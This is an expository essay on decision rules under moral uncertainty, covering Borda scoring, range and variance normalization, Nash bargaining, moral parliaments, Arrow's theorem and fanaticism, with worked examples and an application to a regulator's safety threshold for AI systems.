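In the variance example, each option starts with a weight of 1/4. After the split, the two versions of D have weights of 1/8 each, and both variances stay at 54. The Borda rule now adds the weights of the options ranked below a given option and subtracts the weights of those ranked above it. With weights of 1/3 in the trolley problem, flicking the switch scores 0.167 and doing nothing scores 0.133, both before and after the split. The weights also allow for infinitely many options, since a series such as 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16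 + … has a finite sum.

The repair works whatever the weights are, but the verdict still depends on them. In the trolley problem, let c be the weight on pushing the man. Working through the scores shows that flicking the switch beats doing nothing if c is more than 2/7, and loses if it is less. The choice between those two acts turns entirely on the size that Sophie assigns to a third act, which scores worst under equal weights. (This threshold is derived.)

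Tarsney doubts that any natural way of assigning the weights would keep the Borda rule from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the agent's fundamental prior, the credence she would give to facing each option before she had any evidence. Their weights therefore do not change as she learns. This may be acceptable for one person's decisions, but a public safety check has no single agent whose prior could set the weights. Developers, regulators and users could each give reasons for different weights.

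Giving every registered system equal weight encourages the cloning described above. Giving every developer equal weight would stop a company from gaining by releasing copies, though it could still set up subsidiaries. Weighting systems by usage can perversely make violations count for less because a harmful system is popular, even though it may seem more realistic. For example, if the one system with ten violations accounts for half of all sessions, the standard deviation is again 5, so each violation counts for less.

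Nehring offers a way to calculate weights from the rankings themselves instead of setting them by hand. The weights would then change whenever the rankings did, so a regulator could not publish them in advance. Because developers have to plan around the threshold, it seems better for someone accountable to choose the weights before any candidate's scores are known.

### Which options should set the scale

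The remaining choice is which options to include in the reference set. Narrow scaling uses only the options available in a given decision. Broad scaling uses all conceivable options or, in the version Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, averages the spread over all the decisions the agent might face.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour narrow scaling. Their main practical reason is that people can compare the few available options but do not know where an option ranks among all conceivable ones. They also think narrow scaling works better with theories on which some options are incomparable.

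Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the opposite side, although MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works. They point out that some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but narrow scaling gives both theories the same spread in every decision. It can also produce cycles of preference. They admit that broad scaling is hard to apply, but they aim to say which choices are correct, not to give a usable procedure. The book argues that if theories are incomparable, there is no fact about whether a decision matters more on one than on another, so narrow scaling can't misrepresent it.

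A safety check has to be a usable procedure, which counts against broad scaling. But narrow scaling gives absurd results when the only systems at hand are a candidate and the tolerated system. Whatever the gap between X and T on a measure, the range rule turns their scores into 0 and 1, variance normalization into −1 and 1, and the Borda rule into 1 and −1. The measure with more credence therefore decides the case alone. If the regulator has 51% credence in the rights measure, X fails because of its two violations per thousand sessions, and it would still fail if it had two per billion. (This result is derived.)

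Fixed scaling on a declared reference set lies between these positions. The regulator publishes a list of systems with their weights, computes the ranges, standard deviations or rankings once, and uses them for every candidate. As with broad scaling, a small difference on a measure stays small, because the candidate does not affect the scale. As with narrow scaling, the calculation involves only systems that someone can test. Under the range rule or variance normalization, this gives a constant exchange rate between measures. Developers can know the rate in advance, and releasing near-copies after the list is published does not change it.

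The choice of list remains a matter of judgement. D'Agostino and colleagues observe that how to divide a population into groups for comparison is always a decision that depends on the problem. A list of chatbots might have a wide spread of welfare losses and almost no rights violations, while a list of systems for screening job applicants might have the reverse, so the same candidate system could pass when compared with one list and fail when compared with the other.

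A candidate may also be more harmful than any system on the list. Its range-scaled score then exceeds 1 and its z-score keeps growing with the harm, so both scores still reflect how much worse it is. A Borda score can't fall below its minimum. With 20 reference systems, a candidate scores −20 on that measure whether it is slightly worse than all of them or a thousand times worse. The regulator could add more harmful systems to the list, but that would also change the ranks or the exchange rate for every other system, and one that passed under the old list might fail under the new one.

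## Arguments from bargaining and from a moral parliament

Range, variance and Borda scoring all put rival theories on a common scale before adding up their scores, but bargaining theory doesn't need a common scale. Two people can agree on a deal without knowing which of them cares more about a gain, as long as each knows which deals they would accept. Several philosophers therefore imagine a negotiation in which each moral theory has a representative, and ask what the representatives would agree on.

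### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard solution to bargaining between people in 1950. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a version in which moral theories with more credence have more bargaining power.

The calculation starts from a disagreement point, the outcome each party gets if the talks fail. Let dᵢ be its choiceworthiness on theory i. An option's gain on that theory is CWᵢ(A) − dᵢ. The agent discards any option with a negative gain, because one representative would rather see the talks fail. For each remaining option, she raises every gain to the power of her credence in the theory and multiplies the results:

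N(A) = Π (CWᵢ(A) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

She should choose the option with the highest N.

In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option B scores 0.7 on both, and option C scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The disagreement point scores 0 on both. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in the first theory. A and C each leave one theory with no gain, so N is 0 for both. For B, N is 0.7^0.6 × 0.7^0.4 = 0.7. A lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has expected scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which give an N of about 0.51. B beats every other option and lottery whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%.

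The unit and zero of each theory's scale do not affect how the options are ranked. If CWᵢ becomes aCWᵢ + b, with a positive, then dᵢ becomes adᵢ + b, and b cancels out of the gain. The factor a multiplies N by a^pᵢ for every option, so the ranking stays the same. The regulator's colleague could count violations per ten thousand sessions without changing which system scores higher.

Unlike the rule of following the most likely theory, the Nash rule gives the same answer if a theory is split into equivalent versions, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

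Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum Σ pᵢ log(CWᵢ(A) − dᵢ). Raising a theory's gain from 1 to 2 therefore adds as much to the sum as raising it from 10 to 20, so the rule favours options with some gain under every theory over options with a large gain under only one.

Nash derived the version with equal powers from four axioms. Rescaling a bargainer's utilities must not change the deal. No alternative to the deal may be better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen must not change their choice. This last axiom holds the disagreement point fixed, which is a large assumption.

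### Where to count gains from

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike. Moral theories do not really negotiate, so nothing comparable happens when they "fail to agree", and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the rule work well. They consider three kinds:

- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the lowest score that any available option has on it. No single option need be that bad on every theory.
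- The random dictator point is a lottery in which each theory has a chance equal to its credence of deciding alone.
- An external point comes from outside the comparison, such as the result of doing nothing.

Their example of a grant-maker, Abdullah, shows how much depends on the details. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans, and he is considering four applications.

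| Grant | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

The rat research should not affect the decision, since other grants are better on both theories. But it does if Abdullah has equal credences and uses the anti-utopia point. Without the rat research, that point is (10, 0), and eradicating the disease wins with gains of 5 and 9, because the other two grants each have a gain of zero on one theory. With the rat research on the list, the point drops to (−50, 0), and cash transfers win because 60 × 10 = 600 beats 65 × 9 = 585 (products calculated from the table). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the lowest scores only among undominated options, those for which no other option is at least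 as good on every theory and better on at least one. They point out that the same restriction would protect variance normalization from dominated options.

The disagreement point also affects how much influence an improbable theory has. Expected choiceworthiness can be "fanatical", meaning that a theory with tiny credence determines the decision because its stakes are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer but devotes her life to them because there are about 10¹⁹. Under the Nash rule, multiplying one theory's stakes by a million has no effect. But a representative who would lose heavily if bargaining failed is in a weak bargaining position, however much credence their theory has.

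For example, suppose the ordinary option is 1 unit better than the fanatical one under a theory with 99% credence, but no better than disagreement under a theory with 1% credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition then implies that the fanatical option wins outright if, under the first theory, disagreement is more than 99 units worse than the fanatical option. A regulator who set a very lax disagreement point for her most trusted harm measure would reduce that measure's influence in the same way.

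### One bargain or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection to the Nash rule concerns the size of the decision. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory.

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
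|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the representatives bargain over both choices at once, they choose the second row, which gives each theory its way on the issue it considers more important. If they bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and with the anti-utopia point the rule gives each theory a chance of getting its way equal to its credence. Jenny would then toss one coin about the killing and another about the money, for an expected score of 0 on both theories instead of 9 (derived from the table).

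A bargain can avoid an arbitrary boundary only if it covers everything Jenny will ever decide, and nobody could carry out such a bargain. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as the theories treat the two issues as separable and the exchange rate between them stays fixed.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (*Ergo*, 2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant reply that the boundary need not be arbitrary. They propose that an agent's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can decide on both issues together, so she should take the second row, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. The proposal depends on an account of what a person is able to decide, which they leave for later work. If they are right, a regulator who publishes one safety threshold for all future applicants is making a single large decision, so the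 representatives should perhaps bargain over the threshold instead of over each system.

### Dividing resources in proportion to credence

Many people who are unsure where to donate split their money. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. He finds it plausible that she should divide her donations 60 to 40 between the two causes.

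Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a split. Suppose the theories share a unit, and each holds that a dollar does five times as much good for its preferred cause as for the other. If the banker gives h% to health, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8h, so she should give everything to health.

The Nash rule can support the split. If the value of a donation rises linearly with its size on both theories and gains are measured from the anti-utopia point, N is highest at h = 60. But the rule ranks this split equally with a lottery that has a 60% chance of sending all the money to health charities and a 40% chance of sending it all to climate charities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

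Lloyd also objects that the Nash rule penalizes risk-averse theories. Suppose the value of health donations rises only with the square root of h, so that the health theory ranks a guaranteed donation above a gamble with the same average. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, health gets only half of the money, despite its 60% credence. With the anti-utopia point, it gets about 43% (a derived figure).

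In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness was better than bargaining. They compared bargaining with what they call structural versions, which equalize the range or variance of the theories. Such a rule can ignore dominated options and respond to differences in stakes about as well as the Nash rule can. It also avoids the indifference to lotteries and the dependence on how one divides up decisions, although they think the Nash rule is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism. In the version published in 2024 they are more even-handed and, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, call bargaining neither "obviously superior" nor "clearly inferior".

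#### Theories as property owners

Lloyd's alternative starts from property rights, in which each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory, and may spend or trade it. Plant (2022) explored a similar idea in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Kaczmarek and colleagues developed it into Moral Marketplace Theory. The disagreement point is the outcome in which every representative spends their share as they think best. For the banker, that is the 60–40 split, and neither side can offer the other anything better.

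Trade matters when the representatives would spend their shares on opposing goals. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which recommends funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which recommends funding contraception. If each representative spends half of her money, the effects cancel and the result scores 0 on both theories. Spending all the money on anti-malarial bed nets would score 3 on both. The nets are neither theory's first choice, but they maximize the product of the gains, at 3 × 3 = 9. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash formula with equal powers because credence already determines how much each representative owns.

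A regulator could use this principle to divide a testing budget between harm measures, but she cannot divide an approval this way, and most of the difficulties arise from that.

### When the safe option is nobody's favourite

In moral philosophy, a "Jackson case", named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, is a decision in which the agent should choose an option she knows is not the best, because the alternatives would be reckless given what she doesn't know. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes are trapped in mineshaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B as floodwater rises. The agent finds two moral views equally likely, one on which all these animals count equally and one on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe.

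| Action | Equal-status view | Hierarchical view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore use a lottery to choose which representative decides, with each representative's chance of winning equal to the credence in their theory. Without a deal, the representatives' expected scores are 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft would give them 16 and 8, so they agree in advance to block neither, whoever wins the lottery.

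Such cases do not by themselves favour bargaining over normalization. If a giraffe's life is the common unit, expected choiceworthiness recommends blocking shaft B, by 12.5 to 12. But the range rule also recommends blocking neither, by 0.8 to 0.75. (Both comparisons are derived from the table.)

The lottery is more troubling when no deal is possible. In a trolley case, the agent has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers and 90% credence that pushing him would violate his rights. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives the man a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is for the agent to take the action the lottery was most likely to produce, which here is not pushing.

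Lloyd also replaces the Nash formula, because the formula applies only to theories that rank gambles by their expected value. His substitute, Position Maximin, uses only each party's ranking of the options. It considers only options that no other option dominates and that every party likes at least as much as the disagreement point. A party's satisfaction with an option is the fraction of these options that the party ranks no higher than that option. The rule finds the lowest satisfaction any party has with each option, then picks the option for which this minimum is highest.

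In Lloyd's example, three parties rank the options from best to worst as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. Y wins because its least satisfied party has a satisfaction of 2/3, against 1/3 for X and for Z. But these fractions, like Borda scores, depend on the number of options. If X is listed three times, its lowest satisfaction rises to 3/5 and Y's falls to 2/5, so X wins (a derived result).

### The moral parliament

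The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a looser model in 2006 and published a short version in 2009. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. In Bostrom's example, an agent with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate some money to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues to win that one.

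In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a small group of delegates affects the odds, so the majority has a reason to offer it a compromise, whereas under ordinary majority voting a group with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. To avoid choosing an unpopular option by chance, Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes then wins. Real politicians would soon notice this deception, but the delegates are imaginary and can be assumed not to.

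Newberry and Ord illustrate the model with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view that permits only the pork pie, 30% in one that permits only the linguine with clams, 10% in one that permits only the lentil curry, and 20% in one that permits anything but pork. They think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it. But if each delegate voted for a dish their view permits, the curry would get at most 30% of the votes and the pork pie would get 40%. The verdict therefore depends on the negotiation, for which they give no formula.

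They also acknowledge that a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A regulator who compared each new system only with the last one approved could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C, and call each step an improvement. Deciding more issues together reduces the problem but makes the decision harder to work out.

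Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* makes the idea computable by replacing open negotiation with explicit rules. Users assign credences to worldviews, which combine moral theories, values and attitudes to risk. The program then calculates how a set of charitable projects would rate under each worldview, and the user chooses a method for combining the ratings, such as approval voting, Borda scores, Nash bargaining, proportional division or expected choiceworthiness. The tool does not determine which method a moral parliament would use.

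A programmer could therefore compute the Nash product, Position Maximin, proportional shares and vote counts from a list of options, their scores or rankings, and the credences. The two bargaining rules also need a disagreement point. No comparable procedure exists for the delegates' speeches and deals, or for deciding which issues to settle together.

### From choosing an option to passing a system

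All these procedures select from several options, whereas a safety check often has one candidate and two possible verdicts. The adaptations below are derivations. A parliament that can only approve or refuse a system has no compromise to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, it would approve the system with a probability equal to the total credence in the measures that favour it. Without the lottery, the side with more credence would decide alone. The marketplace model gives the same result. To make compromise possible, the regulator would have to add options, such as approval with restrictions, and score each one on every harm measure.

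The Nash product is easier to adapt because it gives every system a score. Lower harm is better, so a system's gain on measure i is gᵢ(s) = dᵢ − hᵢ(s), and its bargaining score is

N(s) = Π gᵢ(s)^wᵢ

The regulator must first fix the disagreement point, which has to be worse than the tolerated system, T, on every measure. The natural outcome if the talks fail is refusal, which leaves the system unused, but no candidate can improve on that under a measure that assigns zero harm to an unused system. T's own scores do not work either. T has no rights violations, so no candidate can do better on that measure, and N can never be positive.

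Since no gain may be negative, each dᵢ also acts as a hard limit, and the rule contains a union check. A program has to test these limits separately before it multiplies the gains, because in the version with equal powers, gains of −2 and −3 have a product of 6, which looks like a success.

The disagreement point also sets the exchange rate. For small changes near system s, one more rights violation per thousand sessions counts for about

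(w_R / w_W) · (g_W(s) / g_R(s))

units of welfare loss. Under variance normalization with fixed scaling, this rate is the same for every system. Here it rises without limit as a system approaches the maximum number of violations. Moving that maximum from 5 to 10 reduces the weight of each violation by more than 60% for a system with two violations, because its gain increases from 3 to 8. If the regulator takes the worst scores on the market as the disagreement point, a developer can therefore make violations count for less by releasing one terrible product. As with fixed scaling, she can prevent this by publishing the disagreement point in advance.

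Approval also requires a minimum bargaining score. A fixed minimum such as 4 would bring back the problem of units, because rescaling a measure multiplies every N by the same factor. The regulator can avoid this by using the tolerated system's score as the minimum, requiring that no gain be negative and that N(s) ≥ N(T).

Nash's axioms assume that the bargainers can agree on lotteries, but a regulator could hardly approve one of two systems by tossing a coin. Suppose three systems have gains of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with equal credences. If lotteries are available, a coin toss between the first two has expected gains of (5, 5) and beats the third. Without lotteries the third wins, although no choice of credences would make it the best on a weighted sum. Newberry and Ord object that expected choiceworthiness neglects such compromises. The regulator can rule out lotteries between systems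 and still compute N, but Nash's axioms then no longer justify using it.

The regulator cannot rule out chance within a system. Suppose half of a system's runs have gains of (20, 0) and the other half have gains of (0, 20). Its average gains are (10, 10), so with equal credences its bargaining score is 10, the same as for a system with gains of (10, 10) in every run. If she instead computes the score for each run and then averages, the first system scores 0 and the second still scores 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula averages first, so it cannot distinguish a reliable compromise from a gamble between extremes. A specification that uses the Nash product has to state which calculation the verifier should perform.

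## Theorems on what combining rules cannot do

Each rule described so far has some flaw, and so will any other rule. Several theorems prove that no rule can satisfy certain reasonable requirements all at once.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known of these theorems in 1951. It concerns ways of combining several people's rankings into one, and it applies to harm measures if each measure takes the place of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists five conditions, which for harm measures amount to the following:

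- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the measures give.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle in which A is safer than B, B safer than C and C safer than A.
- Weak Pareto: if every measure ranks A as less harmful than B, so does the combined ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: no single measure always gets its way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how the measures rank A against B.

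According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no procedure meets all these conditions except in the simplest cases. A credence-weighted vote is enough, for example, when there are only two systems to choose between and no measure has more than half the credence. Arrow's theorem applies once a regulator wants the many comparisons she makes over the years to be consistent with one another, even though each check of one candidate against the tolerated system resembles this simple case.

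Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when numerical scores replace ranks, if one person's units cannot be compared with another's. Independence then means that the comparison of A and B depends only on their scores. The table shows a condition that each rule gives up (the classification is derived).

| Rule | Condition given up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Following the likeliest measure | Non-dictatorship | One measure always prevails |
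| Borda scores | Independence | The gap between two systems depends on how many others rank between them |
| Range or variance normalization | Independence | Other systems' scores set the exchange rate |
| Nash product | Independence | Gains depend on the disagreement point, which acts as a third option |
| Majority voting in a moral parliament | Social ordering | Majority preferences can form a cycle |
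| Union check with the tolerated system's scores as limits | Social ordering | Two systems can each fail when judged against the other |

The regulator's original systems, X and T, illustrate the last row. X fails against T's scores because of its rights violations, and T would fail against X's scores because of its welfare loss. The union check leaves such pairs unranked.

The theorem still applies to fixed scaling, because the verdict on X and T depends on the scores of the systems on the declared list. Those scores stay the same from one application to the next, so this dependence causes problems only if someone revises the list.

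Some economists think Arrow's conditions are too strong. Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that suitably modifying it removes the impossibility. Sen instead questioned the restriction to rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he argued that a planner judging which outcomes are better for society may need comparable measurements of welfare, whereas Arrow held that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". A safety regulator is closer to Sen's planner than to an official counting votes. If she has evidence about how serious a rights violation is compared with a loss of welfare, she can use it to avoid the impossibility.

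### When an unchosen option withdraws

Arrow's independence condition is about changing the rankings of a fixed list of options. A related condition, contraction consistency, is about removing options from the list without changing the rankings. It requires the best options to remain the best if they are still available.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the Borda rule violates this condition when it ranks only the available options. In their example, a manager is choosing between three job applicants and is unsure which attributes are morally relevant. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other offers. The manager has 30% credence in a view that ranks A over B over C, 30% in one that ranks B over C over A, and 40% in one that ranks C over A over B.

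| Applicant | Borda score with all three | Borda score after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – |
| B | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 |

C wins at first, but B wins once A withdraws, because two of the three views, with a combined 60% of the credence, prefer B to C. The result changes even though A would not have got the job anyway and nothing about B or C has changed.

Range and variance normalization cannot avoid this if they use only the available options. As with the Borda rule, they follow the greater credence whenever two options remain. In Jason's case, B beats C by 60% to 40%, C beats A by 70% to 30%, and A beats B by 70% to 30%. Whichever applicant a rule selects from the three, removing one of the others leaves the winner facing someone who beats them. (This is a derivation.)

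This is a problem for safety certificates. Suppose B is the tolerated system, C is a candidate and A is a third company's product, and three harm measures rank them as Jason's three views do. With recomputed scaling, C passes. If the third company then discontinues A, C fails at the next calculation and its certificate lapses, although nobody has changed B, C, the harm measures or the credences. C's developer could not have prevented this by making a safer product, and could not have known in advance that it might happen.

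MacAskill and colleagues accept the violation, with some hesitation. They consider two reasons for wanting contraction consistency. The first is that an agent without it might be open to a "money pump", a series of trades she accepts one by one that leaves her worse off than she started. They doubt that such arguments work, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that a very modest amount of reasoning backwards from later choices defeats Ahmed's response.

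The second reason is tactical voting. A voter can sometimes get a better result under the Borda rule by misreporting a ranking. Moral theories are not agents, so they can't do this, which is a convincing answer for a person deliberating alone. It doesn't protect a regulator, because a company can change the verdict on a rival without lying, by launching or withdrawing a product.

Fixed scaling prevents such lapses until the regulator revises her list. She then has to decide whether old certificates remain valid. If they do, two systems with identical scores may have different legal status. Otherwise, developers face the same lapses, though less often and with notice.

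#### The cost of following pairwise majorities

The Borda rule does not always choose an option that beats every other in a one-to-one comparison. Rules that always choose such an option when one exists are called Condorcet extensions. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that under every Condorcet extension, adding a voter to a group with the same preferences can make the result worse for that group. If a Condorcet extension replaced the Borda rule for handling moral uncertainty, gaining credence in a theory could therefore make the result worse by that theory's own standards.

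MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a military commander who has four options and credence in five theories. They use the Simpson–Kramer method, which selects the option whose worst one-to-one defeat is smallest. At first she has 1/16 credence in the fifth theory, and option D wins. She then hears new arguments for that theory and raises her credence in it to 1/4, reducing the others in proportion. Now B wins, although the fifth theory ranks D above B. A regulator using such a method could become more confident in a harm measure and therefore switch to a system that the measure rates as more harmful. The Borda rule never does this when the list of options is fixed.

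### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson raises a different objection, about a series of choices. An agent has credence 1/2 in each of two theories. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one to 1/2 + ε and lower her credence in the other to 1/2 − ε, where ε is less than 1/4, but she does not know which theory it will favour. Which theory the argument favours also determines which choice she faces.

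| Theory favoured by the news | Option | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up | 5 | 1 |
| First | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Second | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Second | Down | 4 | 4 |

Each choice has only two options, so the Borda rule, range normalization and variance normalization again follow the theory with more credence. The agent therefore goes up whatever it learns.

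Now consider how this plan looks before the news arrives. If the first theory is true, the chance that the news favours it is 1/2 + ε. The expected value of always going up is then

(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

which is less than 4 because ε is less than 1/4. Always going down is worth exactly 4. By symmetry, the same figures hold if the second theory is true. The agent therefore follows a plan that she knows to be worse in expectation whichever theory is correct, and one can see this without comparing the two theories' units.

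The same thing can happen to a regulator who recomputes her scale for each pair of systems (the figures here are derived). Suppose the tolerated system scores 1 on each of two harm measures, and each candidate scores 0 on the measure that new evidence favours and 4 on the other. If ε is 0.1, she approves every candidate, and the expected harm is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 whichever measure is correct, compared with 1 if she had rejected them all.

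In the first version, the news about ethics also determines the choice, which may seem contrived, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which an independent random event settles which choice the agent faces. When ε is less than 1/3, the recommended plan is then worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, while another available plan is worth 6.

#### Replies to the argument

A defender could say that the agent should choose the best plan at the start and keep to it. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then have to ignore moral evidence that arrives later, and that no moment in her life has the authority to bind all the others. Both objections are weaker against a public body. A regulator that fixes the scale can still revise its credences as evidence arrives, and the date it publishes a standard does have special authority, because other people rely on the standard from then on.

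Another reply disputes the probabilities on the grounds that the truth of a moral theory does not cause the news, so perhaps the agent should use a chance of 1/2 throughout. Gustafsson answers with a case in which the theories share a unit and the news raises one theory's credence to 3/4. Going up is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6. Maximizing expected value favours going up, by 4 to 3. But if the whole plan is assessed with a chance of 1/2, always going up is worth 3 on both theories and always going down is worth 4. The proposed test would therefore count against maximizing expected value even when theories are comparable, where that rule seems right.

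The defender might instead widen the set of options that fixes the scale. Gustafsson replies that a set containing all possible options is infinite, so Borda scores are undefined, and that theories such as total utilitarianism have no best or worst option for the range rule to use. One could weight the options using the agent's original prior, but it is hard to see why her past priors should determine what she ought to do now. One could also include every plan that was available at the start. The Borda and range rules then recommend going down both times, but the right choice at each point depends on options the agent can no longer reach.

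This last drawback seems acceptable for a safety standard. People need something constant to measure against, so a list of reference systems can include a discontinued product, just as a physical standard can stay in use after the factory that made it closes.

#### What a fixed scale achieves

Gustafsson notes that maximizing expected value always avoids the problem if the exchange rate between theories stays the same, even if the rate is arbitrary. In the example above, a lopsided rate could favour going up after one piece of news, but no single rate favours it in both cases. Range and variance normalization with fixed scaling avoid the problem because each produces one constant rate.

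A fixed list does not protect the Borda rule in the same way, at least when the measures have meaningful numbers (the next two examples are derivations). Suppose that on both measures, nine reference systems score between 0 and 1 and only one scores between 1 and 4. A candidate then gains nine places by improving from 1 to 0 but loses only one by worsening from 1 to 4. The regulator again approves every candidate in the harm example, and the expected harm is again 1.6 instead of 1.

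The Nash product can also fail in the opposite direction, by favouring compromise too much. Suppose going up brings a gain of 10 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, while going down brings 4 on both. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the product for going up is 10^0.6 × 1^0.4 ≈ 3.98, just below the 4 for going down, so the rule selects going down. Yet always going up has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 on each theory. Bargaining once over the whole plan would avoid this mistake, but a regulator who scores each candidate separately would make it.

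Gustafsson does not infer from this that a constant exchange rate is correct. Even if all moral theories shared a universal scale, there could be two versions of utilitarianism that differed only in that the second made everything twice as important. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favor either version, so an arbitrary division of credence between them would replace the arbitrary choice of exchange rate. He concludes that maximizing expected value might still be the best approach available.

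### Fanaticism

The drawback of a constant exchange rate is fanaticism, in which an improbable theory with enormous stakes dominates a decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism formally and illustrates it with a firefighting robot.

The robot has time for only one of two rooms. In the room on the right, a collapsed person will die without help. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance they are still inside. The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where it would save two people on average. Its version of deontology, a theory of strict duties, favours the right room, where someone is visibly in danger. The robot has only 1% credence in deontology, but deontology's numbers are much larger.

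| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right, as deontology recommends, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that recommends the opposite.

Formally, a group of theories is dominant if the combined ranking matches the one those theories would produce alone and differs from the one the remaining theories would produce. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any set of options and any initial theories, one can add a dominant group with total credence of at most k. The definition requires this for any options and theories because a theory with little credence may reasonably break a tie. Szabo and colleagues call a rule Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every k above zero. They prove that maximizing expected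 choiceworthiness is Pascalian. Maximin, which ranks each option by the lowest score any theory gives it and ignores credences, is also Pascalian.

They propose two alternatives borrowed from statistics. The k-trimmed mean sorts the theories' scores for an option, discards the highest and lowest, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the robot discards deontology's scores for both rooms. Only −1 and −2 remain, so it goes left. The trimmed mean is not fanatical at levels up to k, but it is at every level above k. The weighted median takes the middle score, with at most half the credence above it and at most half below. It also sends the robot left, and it is not fanatical at any level below one half.

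Neither method solves the regulator's original problem, because Szabo and colleagues assume that all scores are already on one scale. A regulator cannot meaningfully sort a welfare loss of 16 and a rate of two violations from low to high until someone has made them comparable. Resistance to fanaticism also has a drawback. If one theory has more than half the credence, the median is that theory's score, however much is at stake under the others. Szabo and colleagues suggest trimming a moderate amount as a compromise, but even that could be a mistake for a safety check, since the removed score may be the only one that indicates a risk of catastrophe.

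#### Normalizing the stakes away

Range normalization reverses the robot's decision (calculated from the table). It gives the better room 1 and the worse room 0 on each theory, so the left room scores 0.99 overall and the right room 0.01. Variance normalization and the Borda rule also send the robot left.

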